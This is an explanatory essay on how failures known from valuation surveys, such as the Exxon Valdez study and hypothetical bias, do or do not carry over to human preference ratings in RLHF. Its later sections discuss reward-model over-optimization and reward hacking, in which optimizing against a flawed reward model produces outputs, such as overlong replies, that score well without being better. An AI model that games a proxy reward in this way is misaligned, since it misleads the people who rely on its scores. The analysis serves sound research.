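# Where the comparison between monetary valuation surveys and human ratings of AI outputs breaks down

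## What valuation surveys and ratings of AI outputs ask people to do

Contingent valuation is a survey method that economists use to put a money value on goods without a market price, such as a clean river or a bird species that most people will never see. An interviewer describes the good and a program that would provide or protect it, then asks what the respondent would pay. Economists use the answers to estimate willingness to pay (WTP), the most money a person would give up to get the good.

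Companies that build AI chatbots also ask people constructed questions. A rater is anyone, paid or not, whose judgments of AI outputs become training or evaluation data. In the usual task, a pairwise comparison, the rater reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train a separate reward model on these picks, then use its scores to train the chatbot. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

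Some researchers now cite the long record of failures in valuation surveys as a warning about human ratings of AI outputs. How much this warning applies depends on how similar the two tasks are.

### One contingent valuation interview

On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Fishermen could document lost income, but most Americans who minded the spill had never been near the Sound, and no market price measured their loss. Economists use the term passive-use value for the worth people attach to a place or species without using it. The State of Alaska was preparing to sue and paid for a survey to estimate the loss of this value. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes the survey step by step.

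The team spent eighteen months developing the questionnaire, using six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a national sample of homes, and three quarters of the eligible households took part. Interviews lasted about 40 minutes, and nearly half of that time was spent informing the respondent.

The description of the good came first. Respondents did not know when the interview began that it was about the oil spill. The interviewer showed them maps and photographs of the Sound, traced the oil along the shore, and presented a card on the bird deaths. Searchers had found 22,600 dead birds; scientists put the true number between 75,000 and 150,000 and expected the populations to recover within three to five years. The team deliberately leaned toward understating the harm. They left out pictures of oiled birds, and the interviewer said that the spill threatened none of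 Alaska's bird species with extinction.

Respondents then learned about the program, under which two large Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound and, if one ran aground, keep the oil from spreading. The program would run for ten years, by which time all tankers had to have double hulls.

A survey of this kind also needs a payment vehicle, a way for the money to reach the program, such as a tax, a water bill or a donation. This survey used a one-time federal tax on households, along with a one-time tax on the oil companies. The team had tried higher oil prices as an alternative in two pilots, but Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had made gasoline prices too unstable to use in the question.

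Just before the vote, the interviewer reminded respondents of their budget constraint, the limit that income sets on spending. The interviewer explained that some people vote against the program because they cannot afford the sum or because it would leave them less money for things that matter more to them. The interviewer also told respondents that "no" was a respectable answer.

Respondents said whether they would vote for the program if it cost their household a stated amount. The team split the sample at random into four groups, which heard $10, $30, $60 or $120. Support fell as the price rose, from 67% at $10 to 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. A follow-up question offered a higher price to those who had said yes and a lower one to everyone else. Near the end, supporters who described their support as weak could take back their vote.

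No respondent ever named a figure, so the mean has to come out of the pattern of votes. Two votes place a person's WTP in an interval. Someone who accepts $30 and refuses $60 lies somewhere between the two. Carson and colleagues estimated the share of people in each interval and counted everybody at the interval's lower end:

0.286 × $0 + 0.029 × $5 + 0.150 × $10 + 0.157 × $30 + 0.157 × $60 + 0.132 × $120 + 0.088 × $250 ≈ $53.60

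This is a floor for the mean, and about $22 of it comes from the 9% of people estimated to be above $250. When the team fitted a smooth curve to the same votes, they got a mean of $97 and a median of $30. So the dollar figure depends a good deal on the statistical method, even in a careful survey. The original study multiplied the median by the number of English-speaking households and estimated the nation's loss at $2.8 billion or more.

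### The NOAA panel and the known failures

In 1989 a federal court ruled that passive-use losses count as damages, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write rules for assessing them. Critics, many of them writing in a conference volume that Exxon sponsored, argued that contingent valuation could not measure such losses at all. So NOAA asked a panel of social scientists, led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether the method was reliable enough to use.

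*Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) concluded that surveys can be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment" if researchers follow strict guidelines. These included personal interviews, a yes/no vote at a stated cost instead of an open question, and a forceful reminder of substitutes for the good. Carson and colleagues, who designed the Alaska survey and so are not neutral, say it already met most of the guidelines. However, the panel faulted them for not testing well enough whether respondents believed the stated recovery time.

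The critics' charges, together with older findings from opinion polling and psychology, make up the stock of survey failures that people now bring to AI ratings:

- Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the payment is real.
- Scope insensitivity means that stated values barely rise when the quantity of the good rises greatly.
- Warm glow is satisfaction from the act of supporting a cause, whatever the amount of good achieved.
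- Respondents may forget their budget and name or accept sums they would never spend.
- Willingness to accept (WTA), the least a person would take, in money, to give a good up, often comes out far above WTP for the same good.
- A protest answer is a "no" from someone who values the good but thinks another party should pay.
- Respondents may give the answer they think the interviewer would like.
- Equivalent questions can draw different answers when the wording or the order changes.
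- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the matter.
- A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, out of whatever the question makes salient.

Only some of these failures depend on a price or a public good (a good that one person's use does not reduce and that nobody can easily be excluded from using). The last four can occur wherever people answer questions.

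### One rating task

Suppose a prompt asks for a tenant's letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The chatbot in training, or a closely related model, writes two letters. One is short and firm, while the other fills a page and quotes the tenancy rules. A rater reads both and records which is better.

The form of the answer varies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, shows a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no tie option. Developers typically drop the strength of the preference before training and keep only which output won. The winner can still be a bad output. If two letters both get the law wrong, the pair still goes into the data, because all that matters is which one was preferred.

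Developers use a large set of these choices to train the reward model, which takes a prompt and a single output and returns a number. Training adjusts the reward model until outputs that won tend to score higher than outputs that lost. This usually involves the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one output is preferred. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot toward the kind of reply that scores well. No human reads most of these later replies. Another method, direct preference optimization, trains the chatbot on the choices in one stage, without a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, covers both methods.

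The Alaska team tested one question for a year and a half before they trusted it. In Lambert's account, a buyer of AI ratings instead agrees on instructions with a vendor and then receives data in weekly batches, for example over six weeks on a contract of about $500,000, and expects to throw out a good part of the early batches. Lambert also says that researchers have hardly studied how small changes in the rating interface affect the answers. Survey researchers have studied the equivalent question for decades.

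### Three kinds of rater

Much of the data for the best-known chatbots comes from paid annotators. They follow guidelines, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, so their choices reflect the developer's idea of a good answer as well as their own taste. Anthropic hires such workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

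Volunteers rate outputs on public comparison sites, the most familiar being Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two models and votes for one of them or for a tie. Visitors receive no guidelines and are not paid. The votes are used mainly to rank models.

Ordinary users of a product rate replies in passing, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They usually judge a single reply, although some products occasionally show two and ask them to choose. Unlike annotators and, often, volunteers, users wanted the reply for some purpose. Companies differ in whether they use the clicks to train later models or only to help evaluate them. Anthropic states that the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports.

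A claim about "human ratings" can therefore hold for one of these groups but not another. For instance, an annotator has an employer to satisfy, while an Arena visitor can leave at any time.

### What human ratings still do

Human raters no longer supply all of the training signal. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check whether an answer is correct, and developers use the result as the reward. Elsewhere, another AI model judges the outputs. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of this idea, a model compares outputs against a written set of principles.

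Even so, human feedback "continues to play a central role in post-training", the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic and are in a position to know, though the paper makes the remark in passing and gives no figure. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also says that most model providers depend heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and disclose little about how they do it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) says that human preferences remain central in safety training, personalization and evaluation. No program can check the answer in these areas.

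Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to produce it. Human ratings seem to matter most on questions of taste, tone and values, though probably nobody outside the AI companies can say how much.

### The survey format closest to a pairwise comparison

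Economists also use choice experiments, which look more like a choice between two letters than a vote on a tax does. Respondents compare bundles of attributes, one of which is a price. A survey about a river might offer three options. Plan A would return fish to half the river and add $20 a year to the water bill. Plan B would return fish to the whole river, make swimming safe and add $60 a year. The third option would change nothing and cost nothing. Respondents usually work through several such cards in a row. Researchers use the choices to estimate the weight of each attribute, then divide it by the weight on price to get the willingness to pay (WTP) for that attribute.

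Without the price and the "no change" option, the card would be close to a rating task, with length, tone and accuracy in place of fish and swimming. The price provides a unit for measuring value, and "no change" lets a respondent say that neither plan is worth having. Unless the interface has a button for "both are bad", a rater who dislikes both letters has to pick one or declare a tie, and neither answer records the dislike.

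Arrow and colleagues nearly proposed a pairwise comparison. Market researchers had found that surveys estimate relative demand better than absolute demand, so the panel suggested valuing a few standard oil spills once, with great care. Respondents to later surveys could then say whether they would pay much more, more, about the same, less or much less to prevent a new spill than to prevent a standard one. This is almost exactly the five-point scale in Lambert's book. Ratings have an advantage here, since raters make only the relative judgment that people seem to manage better. But the panel could have used the standard spill's dollar value to convert relative answers into money, and raters have no reference output with a known value.

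### Why anyone compares the two

Researchers use both methods because they lack more direct evidence. People who value a distant coast without visiting it leave no purchases or trips for an economist to study. Lambert gives a similar reason for collecting preference data, which is that nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a reply, so their choices have to be used instead. In both cases, researchers ask people questions they would not otherwise have faced and treat the answers as evidence of what they value.

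Ghafouri and colleagues object to that last step. They argue that RLHF rests on three assumptions: each person has a preference about an output, the task captures it, and combining many answers recovers the true signal. Most of the debate has been about how to combine answers, but they doubt the first two assumptions. They base this on research into public opinion and human judgment, which finds that people often answer without holding an opinion or form one on the spot.

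The same research links contingent valuation to ratings of AI outputs. Arrow and colleagues observed that valuation surveys are meant to measure a fact, an amount of money, but require the sort of response people give to attitude questions, and so risk the same wording effects. If the panel was right, money questions and preference ratings share a weakness that has nothing to do with money. Ghafouri and colleagues limit the claim, accepting that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract question, and that raters probably have stable preferences where one output is clearly better. They worry about contested or unfamiliar matters, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

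The table compares the Alaska interview with the rating of AI outputs on the points where the two tasks differ most.

| | Contingent valuation interview | Rating of AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Household income; the interviewer points out that the money would no longer be there for other things | None; choosing one output uses up nothing the rater owns |
| Payment | A one-time federal tax of a stated amount, which nobody actually collects | No price on either output; annotators receive pay, volunteers and users do not |
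| Type of good | A public good: protection of a coast, for everyone or for no one | A reply to one prompt, although the trained model later serves many people |
| Inspection | Maps, photographs and a spoken description of a plan that does not yet exist | The full outputs are on the screen, although some of their claims may be hard to check |
| Stakes | A possible influence on policy and on the respondent's own taxes | Continued work for the annotator, little for the volunteer, a usable answer for the user |
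| Repetition | One main question, with a follow-up at a second price | Many judgments by each annotator; as many or as few as they like for volunteers and users |

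## How an answering error reaches a reward model

A failure that economists know from valuation surveys will distort a reward model only if two conditions hold:

1. The cause of the failure is present in the rating task.
2. The error survives the format of the data.

Two tasks can look alike without sharing the causes of an answering error, as protest answers show. A respondent in Alaska might have voted against the tax because she thought the oil companies should pay for the escort ships. A rater who chooses between two letters to a landlord isn't asked to pay for anything, so she has no such reason to protest.

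How much a rater's wish to please distorts the data depends on the rating format. Some survey respondents say yes because they think the interviewer would like a yes, and a rater may be generous for a similar reason. A thumbs-up button records that generosity as extra approval. In a pairwise comparison, she has to pick one letter however much she likes both, so equal generosity toward them leaves no trace in the data. But if she is generous only toward confident wording, and only one of the letters is confident, the comparison does record the error.

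### When the causes are in dispute

Researchers disagree about what causes several of the survey failures, which seems to leave the test without a starting point. In scope insensitivity, for example, respondents may offer the same sum to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 because they are paying for warm glow, which saving any number of birds provides. They may instead picture a single oil-soaked bird and hardly take in the number. Or they may doubt that the program would save more birds in one case than in the other.

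These explanations lead to different predictions about raters. If warm glow is responsible, raters should distinguish a reply with one factual mistake from a reply with ten, because choosing a reply doesn't support a cause. If people judge by a single vivid image, raters may be nearly as harsh on one mistake as on ten. Doubt about stated quantities should matter little when raters can count the mistakes on the screen. A researcher could test these predictions by putting one, three or ten obvious mistakes in otherwise identical replies and showing each version to a separate group of raters.

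The test is still useful when the causes of a failure are disputed. If the rating task lacks every plausible cause, the failure should be absent whichever explanation is right. If the task lacks only some of them, the prediction is less certain, but the ratings can help settle the dispute.

### What cancels in a comparison

Whether an error survives the format depends largely on the formula that links choices to scores. Liu and colleagues give the Bradley-Terry model in its usual form. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, then

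P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two outputs have equal scores, the probability that a rater chooses A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's score rises further above the other's. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose the short letter about the broken boiler deserves a score of 2.0 and the full-page one deserves 1.5. Raters should then choose the short letter 62% of the time. The table shows what happens when raters' judgments go wrong in three ways.

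| Error in the raters' judgment | Short letter | Long letter | Difference | Share choosing the short letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Add 1 to both | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Multiply both by 1.35 | 2.7 | 2.025 | 0.675 | 66% |
| Add 0.8 to the longer letter | 2.0 | 2.3 | −0.3 | 43% |

Adding 1 to both scores doesn't change the formula's result, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Liu and colleagues point out that no amount of comparison data can therefore reveal a reward model's zero point, so developers have to choose it by convention.

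Multiplying both scores by 1.35 makes the raters look more decisive but doesn't change the order of the scores. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, note that rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing how random the choices are. A rater who exaggerates every difference therefore looks the same as one who judges more consistently. Some models that Liu and colleagues review give each rater such a multiplier and treat it as a measure of reliability.

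Developers usually need a reward model to put outputs in the right order. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that this is all it has to do, because any stretching of the scores that preserves the ranking leaves the same output on top. Stretching has one side effect in reinforcement learning, where developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. Making the scores 1.35 times as large has the same effect as cutting that penalty by about a quarter, but developers can raise the penalty to compensate.

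With the bonus of 0.8 for length, raters choose the short letter only 43% of the time, and the only score difference that fits that share is −0.3. Nothing in the choices distinguishes the bonus from actual quality, so the trained reward model ranks the worse letter higher. This error is feature-linked, meaning that it depends on a trait of the output, such as its length, and so differs between the two outputs.

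If people would really pay $20 on average but overstate this by a factor of 1.35, the survey mean is $27. Adding $7 to every answer would produce the same wrong figure. Economists run the survey to estimate this amount, so hypothetical bias could ruin a valuation survey and yet mostly cancel in a set of comparisons, even if raters exaggerated just as much.

However, this works only if the exaggeration is uniform. People might overstate their concern for safety but not their concern for speed. They would then choose cautious replies more often than their real priorities justify, and the error would be feature-linked.

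Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that a rater's impression of an output is its true value plus a personal bias, and that the rater picks the output that makes the better impression. The formula follows if, for every prompt and every pair, the difference between the two biases is a random draw from one particular bell-shaped distribution centered on zero. A taste for length breaks this condition because the difference in bias then tends to favor the longer output, so it isn't centered on zero.

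Developers can also misread raters who make no mistake. In robotics and games, people often compare two short clips of an agent, and under the standard model, they favor the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding toward a wall and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scraped car has lost points so far, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the car that is about to crash. Knox and colleagues assumed instead that people judge how far the agent's decisions in each clip depart from the best possible ones. In a simple grid world, this assumption predicted people's choices better and led to agents whose behavior suited people better.

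### Ratings pooled over prompts and raters

These errors cancel because the same rater judges two outputs for the same prompt. They may not cancel when each rater scores outputs from 0 to 100 and developers pool all the scores.

Suppose one letter deserves a score of 60 and another 70. A generous rater, who adds 20 points to everything, sees only the first letter and gives it 80. An accurate rater sees only the second and gives it 70. In the pooled data, the worse letter is ahead by 10 points. If the generous rater had scored both, the scores would have been 80 and 90, in the right order.

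The same thing can happen across prompts. People may give high scores to any friendly exchange and low scores to any reply about tax law, whatever the quality of the writing. A reward model trained on these pooled scores can learn that the subject itself is bad. Comparing two replies about tax law avoids this, because the dislike of the subject applies to both and cancels out.

Developers can correct for some of these errors. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked people what they would pay to improve AI outputs and divided each person's figures by that person's standard deviation, so that people who think in large sums would not dominate. Subtracting each rater's average would similarly correct for raters who score everything generously, as long as raters see outputs of similar quality. Neither correction removes an error tied to a feature of the output, such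 as length, because a rater who overrates long replies also overrates them relative to her own average.

In a dataset where 100 annotators scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators who treated similar prompts consistently gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on average, than those who did not. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that the inconsistency shifts scores in one direction and will not simply average out, which seems right for pooled scores. But part of the 13 points may be a difference in how people use the scale, and that part would have disappeared if each annotator had compared two prompts and picked the more harmful one.

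Two sets of simulations appear to give conflicting results on how much a systematic shift matters. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained models to predict people's numerical ratings from the scores of several AI judges, and corrupted some of the human ratings. With random noise, R² (the share of variation that the models could predict) stayed above 0.50 at 30% contamination. Raters who always scored too high or too low, or who used only a narrow part of the scale, did more harm, and R² fell below 0.40 at 50% contamination. These two figures are for different levels of contamination, so comparing them directly exaggerates the contrast.

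*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), by contrast, found that a systematic shift in the labels had little effect on reward models trained on ordinal labels, which record degrees of preference. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 0.843 with clean labels and between 0.808 and 0.846 with shifted ones. Random errors did more harm, lowering accuracy to 0.757 when they affected half of the labels.

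The difference probably comes from what each team measured. Ratings that are 2 points too high lower R² even if every output keeps its rank. RewardBench measures only whether the better output gets the higher score, so a shift that preserves the order doesn't affect the result. Neither simulation shifted the ratings of long outputs alone, which is the kind of error that would change the order.

### Random error and feature-linked error

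Raters also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the outputs, such as clicking the wrong button or losing concentration. If such slips reverse 20% of the choices between the two letters, the short letter's share falls from 62% to 57%, because it loses 20% of its own choices and gains 20% of the other letter's, which are fewer. The short letter stays ahead until half of all choices are reversed, at which point the labels contain no information. A habit of favoring the output on the left also becomes a random error if the interface assigns the sides at random.

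Collecting more labels reduces random error but doesn't correct for the raters' taste for length. The standard error of a share p estimated from n labels is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far a sample typically lands from the figure that unlimited data would give. If the length bonus has pushed the short letter's share to 43%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 labels and 0.5 points with 10,000. With 100 labels, a developer could not rule out that raters are evenly split, while with 10,000 the developer can be very confident that they prefer the long letter. The larger sample makes the estimate ten times as precise, but the estimate still centers on 43% instead of the correct 62%.

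Developers rarely collect even ten labels for one pair. Sun and colleagues note that each output is normally compared only once, with one other output, whereas models on a public comparison site each took part in more than 26,000 matches on average. The calculation still applies, because a reward model learns from features that many pairs share. It can learn the value of length about as firmly from ten thousand different pairs, each with a longer and a shorter reply, as from ten thousand labels for a single pair.

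Random error can also shrink the gap between the scores a reward model gives to winning and losing outputs. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the winner and loser in a random share of pairs from a public set of human comparisons, then trained reward models on the altered data. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap for one model, while halving it for a larger model took 33%. These figures are in line with the Bradley-Terry formula, under which the gap halves at 25% for closely matched outputs.

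The correlation between length and score also rose as the labels got worse, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. With half swapped, the model could not have learned anything about length or quality from the labels, so the preference for length must have come from the model itself or the training procedure. It seems that random labeling errors can allow a reward model to make errors linked to a feature, such as length, that the raters never made.

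A feature-linked error can matter even if it is smaller than the 0.8 in the example. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions can share errors caused by their state while judging. Its illustration is a shift from 50% to 53% in favor of one output. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a score difference of 0.12 between two outputs that should have equal scores. This difference is calculated, not measured, but it shows how a bias too small to notice in a few hundred labels can become a fixed part of the reward model.

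The reward model may even rely on a trait more than the raters did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how strongly surface features correlate with people's choices and with preference models' choices. It warns that a model can turn a slight pattern in its training data into a strong preference.

### What happens when developers select for a high score

Economists and AI developers also use their results differently. Economists use a survey's mean as one term in a cost-benefit calculation. A program that costs $24 million and benefits a million households would fail that test at the true value of $20 per household but pass at the overstated $27. Approving it would be a mistake, but the overstatement stays at 35% no matter how often officials use the figure.

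Developers use a reward model as a target when they select for high scores. The simplest way is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n replies to a prompt and developers keep the one that the reward model scores highest. A perfect reward model would pick out the best reply, but if the model overrates some trait, a reply can win either because it is good or because it has that trait.

Let each reply have a value and a trait, such as length, that are independent of each other. Both follow a standard normal distribution, so their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. The reward model computes

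score = value + 0.5 × trait

The variance of the score is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.118. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning reply therefore scores about 2.51 × 1.118 = 2.80.

Value accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in the score, and for the same share of the winner's score, which is 2.24. The remaining 0.56 comes from the trait. Because the trait has only half weight in the score, the winner's trait is about 1.12 standard deviations above average. A perfect reward model would have picked a reply with a value of 2.51.

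The developer loses about a tenth of the possible gain in value and gets much longer replies. If the original chatbot's replies averaged 200 words, with a standard deviation of 60, the selected replies would average 267. The reward model also overrates the selected reply, scoring it 2.80 when it is worth 2.24, even though the model's errors average zero across all replies. Liu and colleagues make the general point that a reward model should be judged by its errors on the outputs that optimization selects, rather than by its average accuracy. Those outputs may be rare or absent in the data that raters saw.

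Economists would run into the same problem if an agency surveyed people about a hundred programs and funded only the one with the highest stated value. That program would tend to be one that respondents had overrated. Surveys like the one in Alaska avoid this because they ask about a single good that was not chosen based on respondents' answers.

### Over-optimization

In the best-of-100 example, picking from 10,000 replies instead of 100 would still increase value, to 3.44, while raising the trait to 1.72. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves more generally that when value and error are independent and normally distributed, real value makes up a constant share of every increase in score. If this result always held, more optimization could be wasteful but never harmful.

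Gao and colleagues showed experimentally that optimizing against a reward model can be harmful. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the team trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimized against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling with n as high as 60,000. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, a pattern called reward-model over-optimization.

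For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected outputs have moved from what the chatbot would normally write. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the fall occurs mainly because optimization produces outputs unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better among those the raters saw, the reward model might learn that longer is always better. Optimization would then produce answers far longer than those, where the extra length no longer helps. Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

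The raters in these experiments were in effect perfect, because the gold model's labels always matched its own scores, yet the gold score still fell. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between labels and what people really want would be a further source of over-optimization, which their setup cannot capture. This is a serious gap for feature-linked errors. If people had trained a gold model that overrates length, its score would rise as answers grew longer, and the experiment would not detect the damage.

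*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for direct preference optimization and similar training methods. Smaller models, and models constrained to stay close to the original during training, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in training did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

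Developers can slow the process by collecting new human labels on the chatbot's latest outputs and retraining the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review of this research, the benefit shrinks with each round. New labels can teach the reward model about outputs it had never seen, but they can't correct a preference for longer outputs if the new raters share it.

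Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional comparisons help. They also used a gold model in place of people, with 70 billion parameters, and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the number of candidate replies that gave the highest gold score. The gain in gold score at that number grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several of the tests, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

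According to their theory, the amount of optimization a reward model can withstand also grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. A developer risks over-optimization by going past that limit and gives up some of the possible gain by stopping short of it.

Aouad and colleagues then repeated the experiment with about a third of the labels reversed at random. The peak still followed nearly the same curve, although the fit was somewhat looser. This is reassuring about raters whose careless errors don't favor any kind of output. The team did not try errors that do, and they name a test with human preferences as a next step.

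## No budget constraint

Someone who spends $60 on a train ticket has $60 less for everything else. A survey respondent who votes for a $60 tax also has a limited income, and the interviewer may remind her of it, but she doesn't actually pay. A rater who picks the better of two AI-written letters doesn't imagine paying for either.

The definition of WTP makes the difference clear. Groothuis, Mohr and colleagues (2015), in *Payment and Policy Consequentiality in Contingent Valuation*, write v(q, y) for how well off a person is with an amount q of some good and an income of y. Her WTP for an improvement from q₀ to q₁ is the sum that satisfies

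v(q₁, y − WTP) = v(q₀, y)

Willingness to pay for an improvement is the amount of money a person could give up in exchange for it and be exactly as well off as before. A buyer actually gives up the money, while a survey respondent imagines giving it up. A rater compares v(A, y) with v(B, y), where v is how well off she is, A and B are the outputs, and y is her income. Neither output costs her anything, so her income is the same in both cases.

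Hypothetical bias, in which survey respondents overstate what they would pay, has no direct counterpart in ratings because raters don't state a payment. If a rater exaggerates how much she likes two outputs by the same amount, the comparison between them doesn't change.

The missing budget can still cause two other problems. A choice made without a budget shows which output a rater prefers but not how strongly, and it doesn't account for harm the output does to other people. One proposed way to measure how strongly raters prefer an output is to ask them about money, so the size of hypothetical bias matters here too.

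### How far stated payments exceed real ones

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 83 comparisons of stated and real payments from 28 studies. It excludes studies that used different methods for the two, because the change of method could itself create a gap. The median ratio of stated to real payment was 1.35, but the mean was 2.60. Half of the ratios lay between 0.85 and 1.50, and the highest was 25. The ten highest averaged 10.3 and the other 73 averaged 1.54, so a few high ratios account for most of the bias in the mean.

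Later reviews cover more studies. Penn and Hu's *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018) covers 131 studies of public and private goods. Their average comes from a university press release, Crane's *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018). Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (2020) covers only things people can buy. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (2019), by Kanya, Saghera and colleagues, deals mainly with the use of such surveys in health care. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* updates the earlier meta-analyses with a different statistical model.

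| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Stated payment divided by real payment |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 comparisons from 28 studies | Median 1.35, mean 2.60 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 studies | Almost 2 on average |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 comparisons from 77 studies of consumer goods | 1.21 on average |
| Kanya and colleagues | 159 comparisons from 50 papers | Mean 3.2, pooled estimate 1.79 |
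| *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* | 462 observations from 87 studies | About 2 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of average. Suppose five studies find ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 10. The median is 1.35 and the mean is 3.0. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1.9, because it reduces the influence of the 10. Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged logarithms and also dropped two comparisons in which the two sums differed by a factor of eight or nine, which helps explain why their figure is the lowest. Consumer goods may also be easier to value than a distant coast.

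Hu told Crane that the gap may be larger than the experiments indicate, because people making "real" payments may not spend as they would in a shop if they know someone is watching. According to Groothuis and colleagues, Carson, Groves and List think instead that many experiments exaggerate the gap by asking questions whose answers could not affect anything.

### Whether people forget their budgets

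Economists often suspect that respondents overstate what they would pay because they don't think about what they can afford. Schmidt and Bijmolt predict from this that the bias should be larger for expensive products. Almost anyone can afford a cheap product, so the budget should make little difference to the answer, but with an expensive one, people can name sums they could never spend.

They found only weak support for it. Each extra dollar of product value raised the ratio of stated to real payment by 0.02%, or about 2% for an extra $100, and the effect disappeared in their simpler model. Murphy and colleagues found a much stronger pattern. In their basic equation, the ratio is 1.84 when people state $7.18 and 2.59 when they state $26.55. Some of this increase would appear even if budgets had no effect, because a study in which people happen to overstate a lot will have both a higher stated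 value and a higher ratio. The paper also gives a ratio of "essentially one" for a stated value of $10, which is inconsistent with a ratio that rises from 1.84 at $7.18.

If people overstate what they would pay because they forget their budgets, those with little money should overstate more. Students usually have little money, but the evidence on them is contradictory. Murphy and colleagues found more bias among students, though they could not separate this from the effect of answering in a classroom or laboratory. Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 11% less bias among students, and Crane reports that Penn and Hu found students no less reliable than other people.

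Budget reminders test the explanation more directly. The NOAA panel recommended them, and Loomis, Gonzalez-Caban and Gregory (1994), in *Do Reminders of Substitutes and Budget Constraints Influence Contingent Valuation Estimates?*, soon checked whether they worked. They mailed out two versions of a survey on reducing fire hazards in Oregon's old-growth forests, identical except that one reminded people of their budgets and of other forests or resources they might prefer to protect. Mean WTP was the same in both.

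Making people work through their budgets seems to have more effect than reminding them that their money is limited. In *Testing for Budget Constraint Effects in a National Advisory Referendum Survey* (2005), Li, Berrens and colleagues asked Americans whether they would vote for the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, if it cost them a stated amount in higher energy prices. Everyone heard a standard reminder that the money would not be available for groceries or car payments. A randomly chosen group also had to estimate what share of their income was left after the bills, and what share of that they gave to environmental causes. These two questions lowered their willingness to pay.

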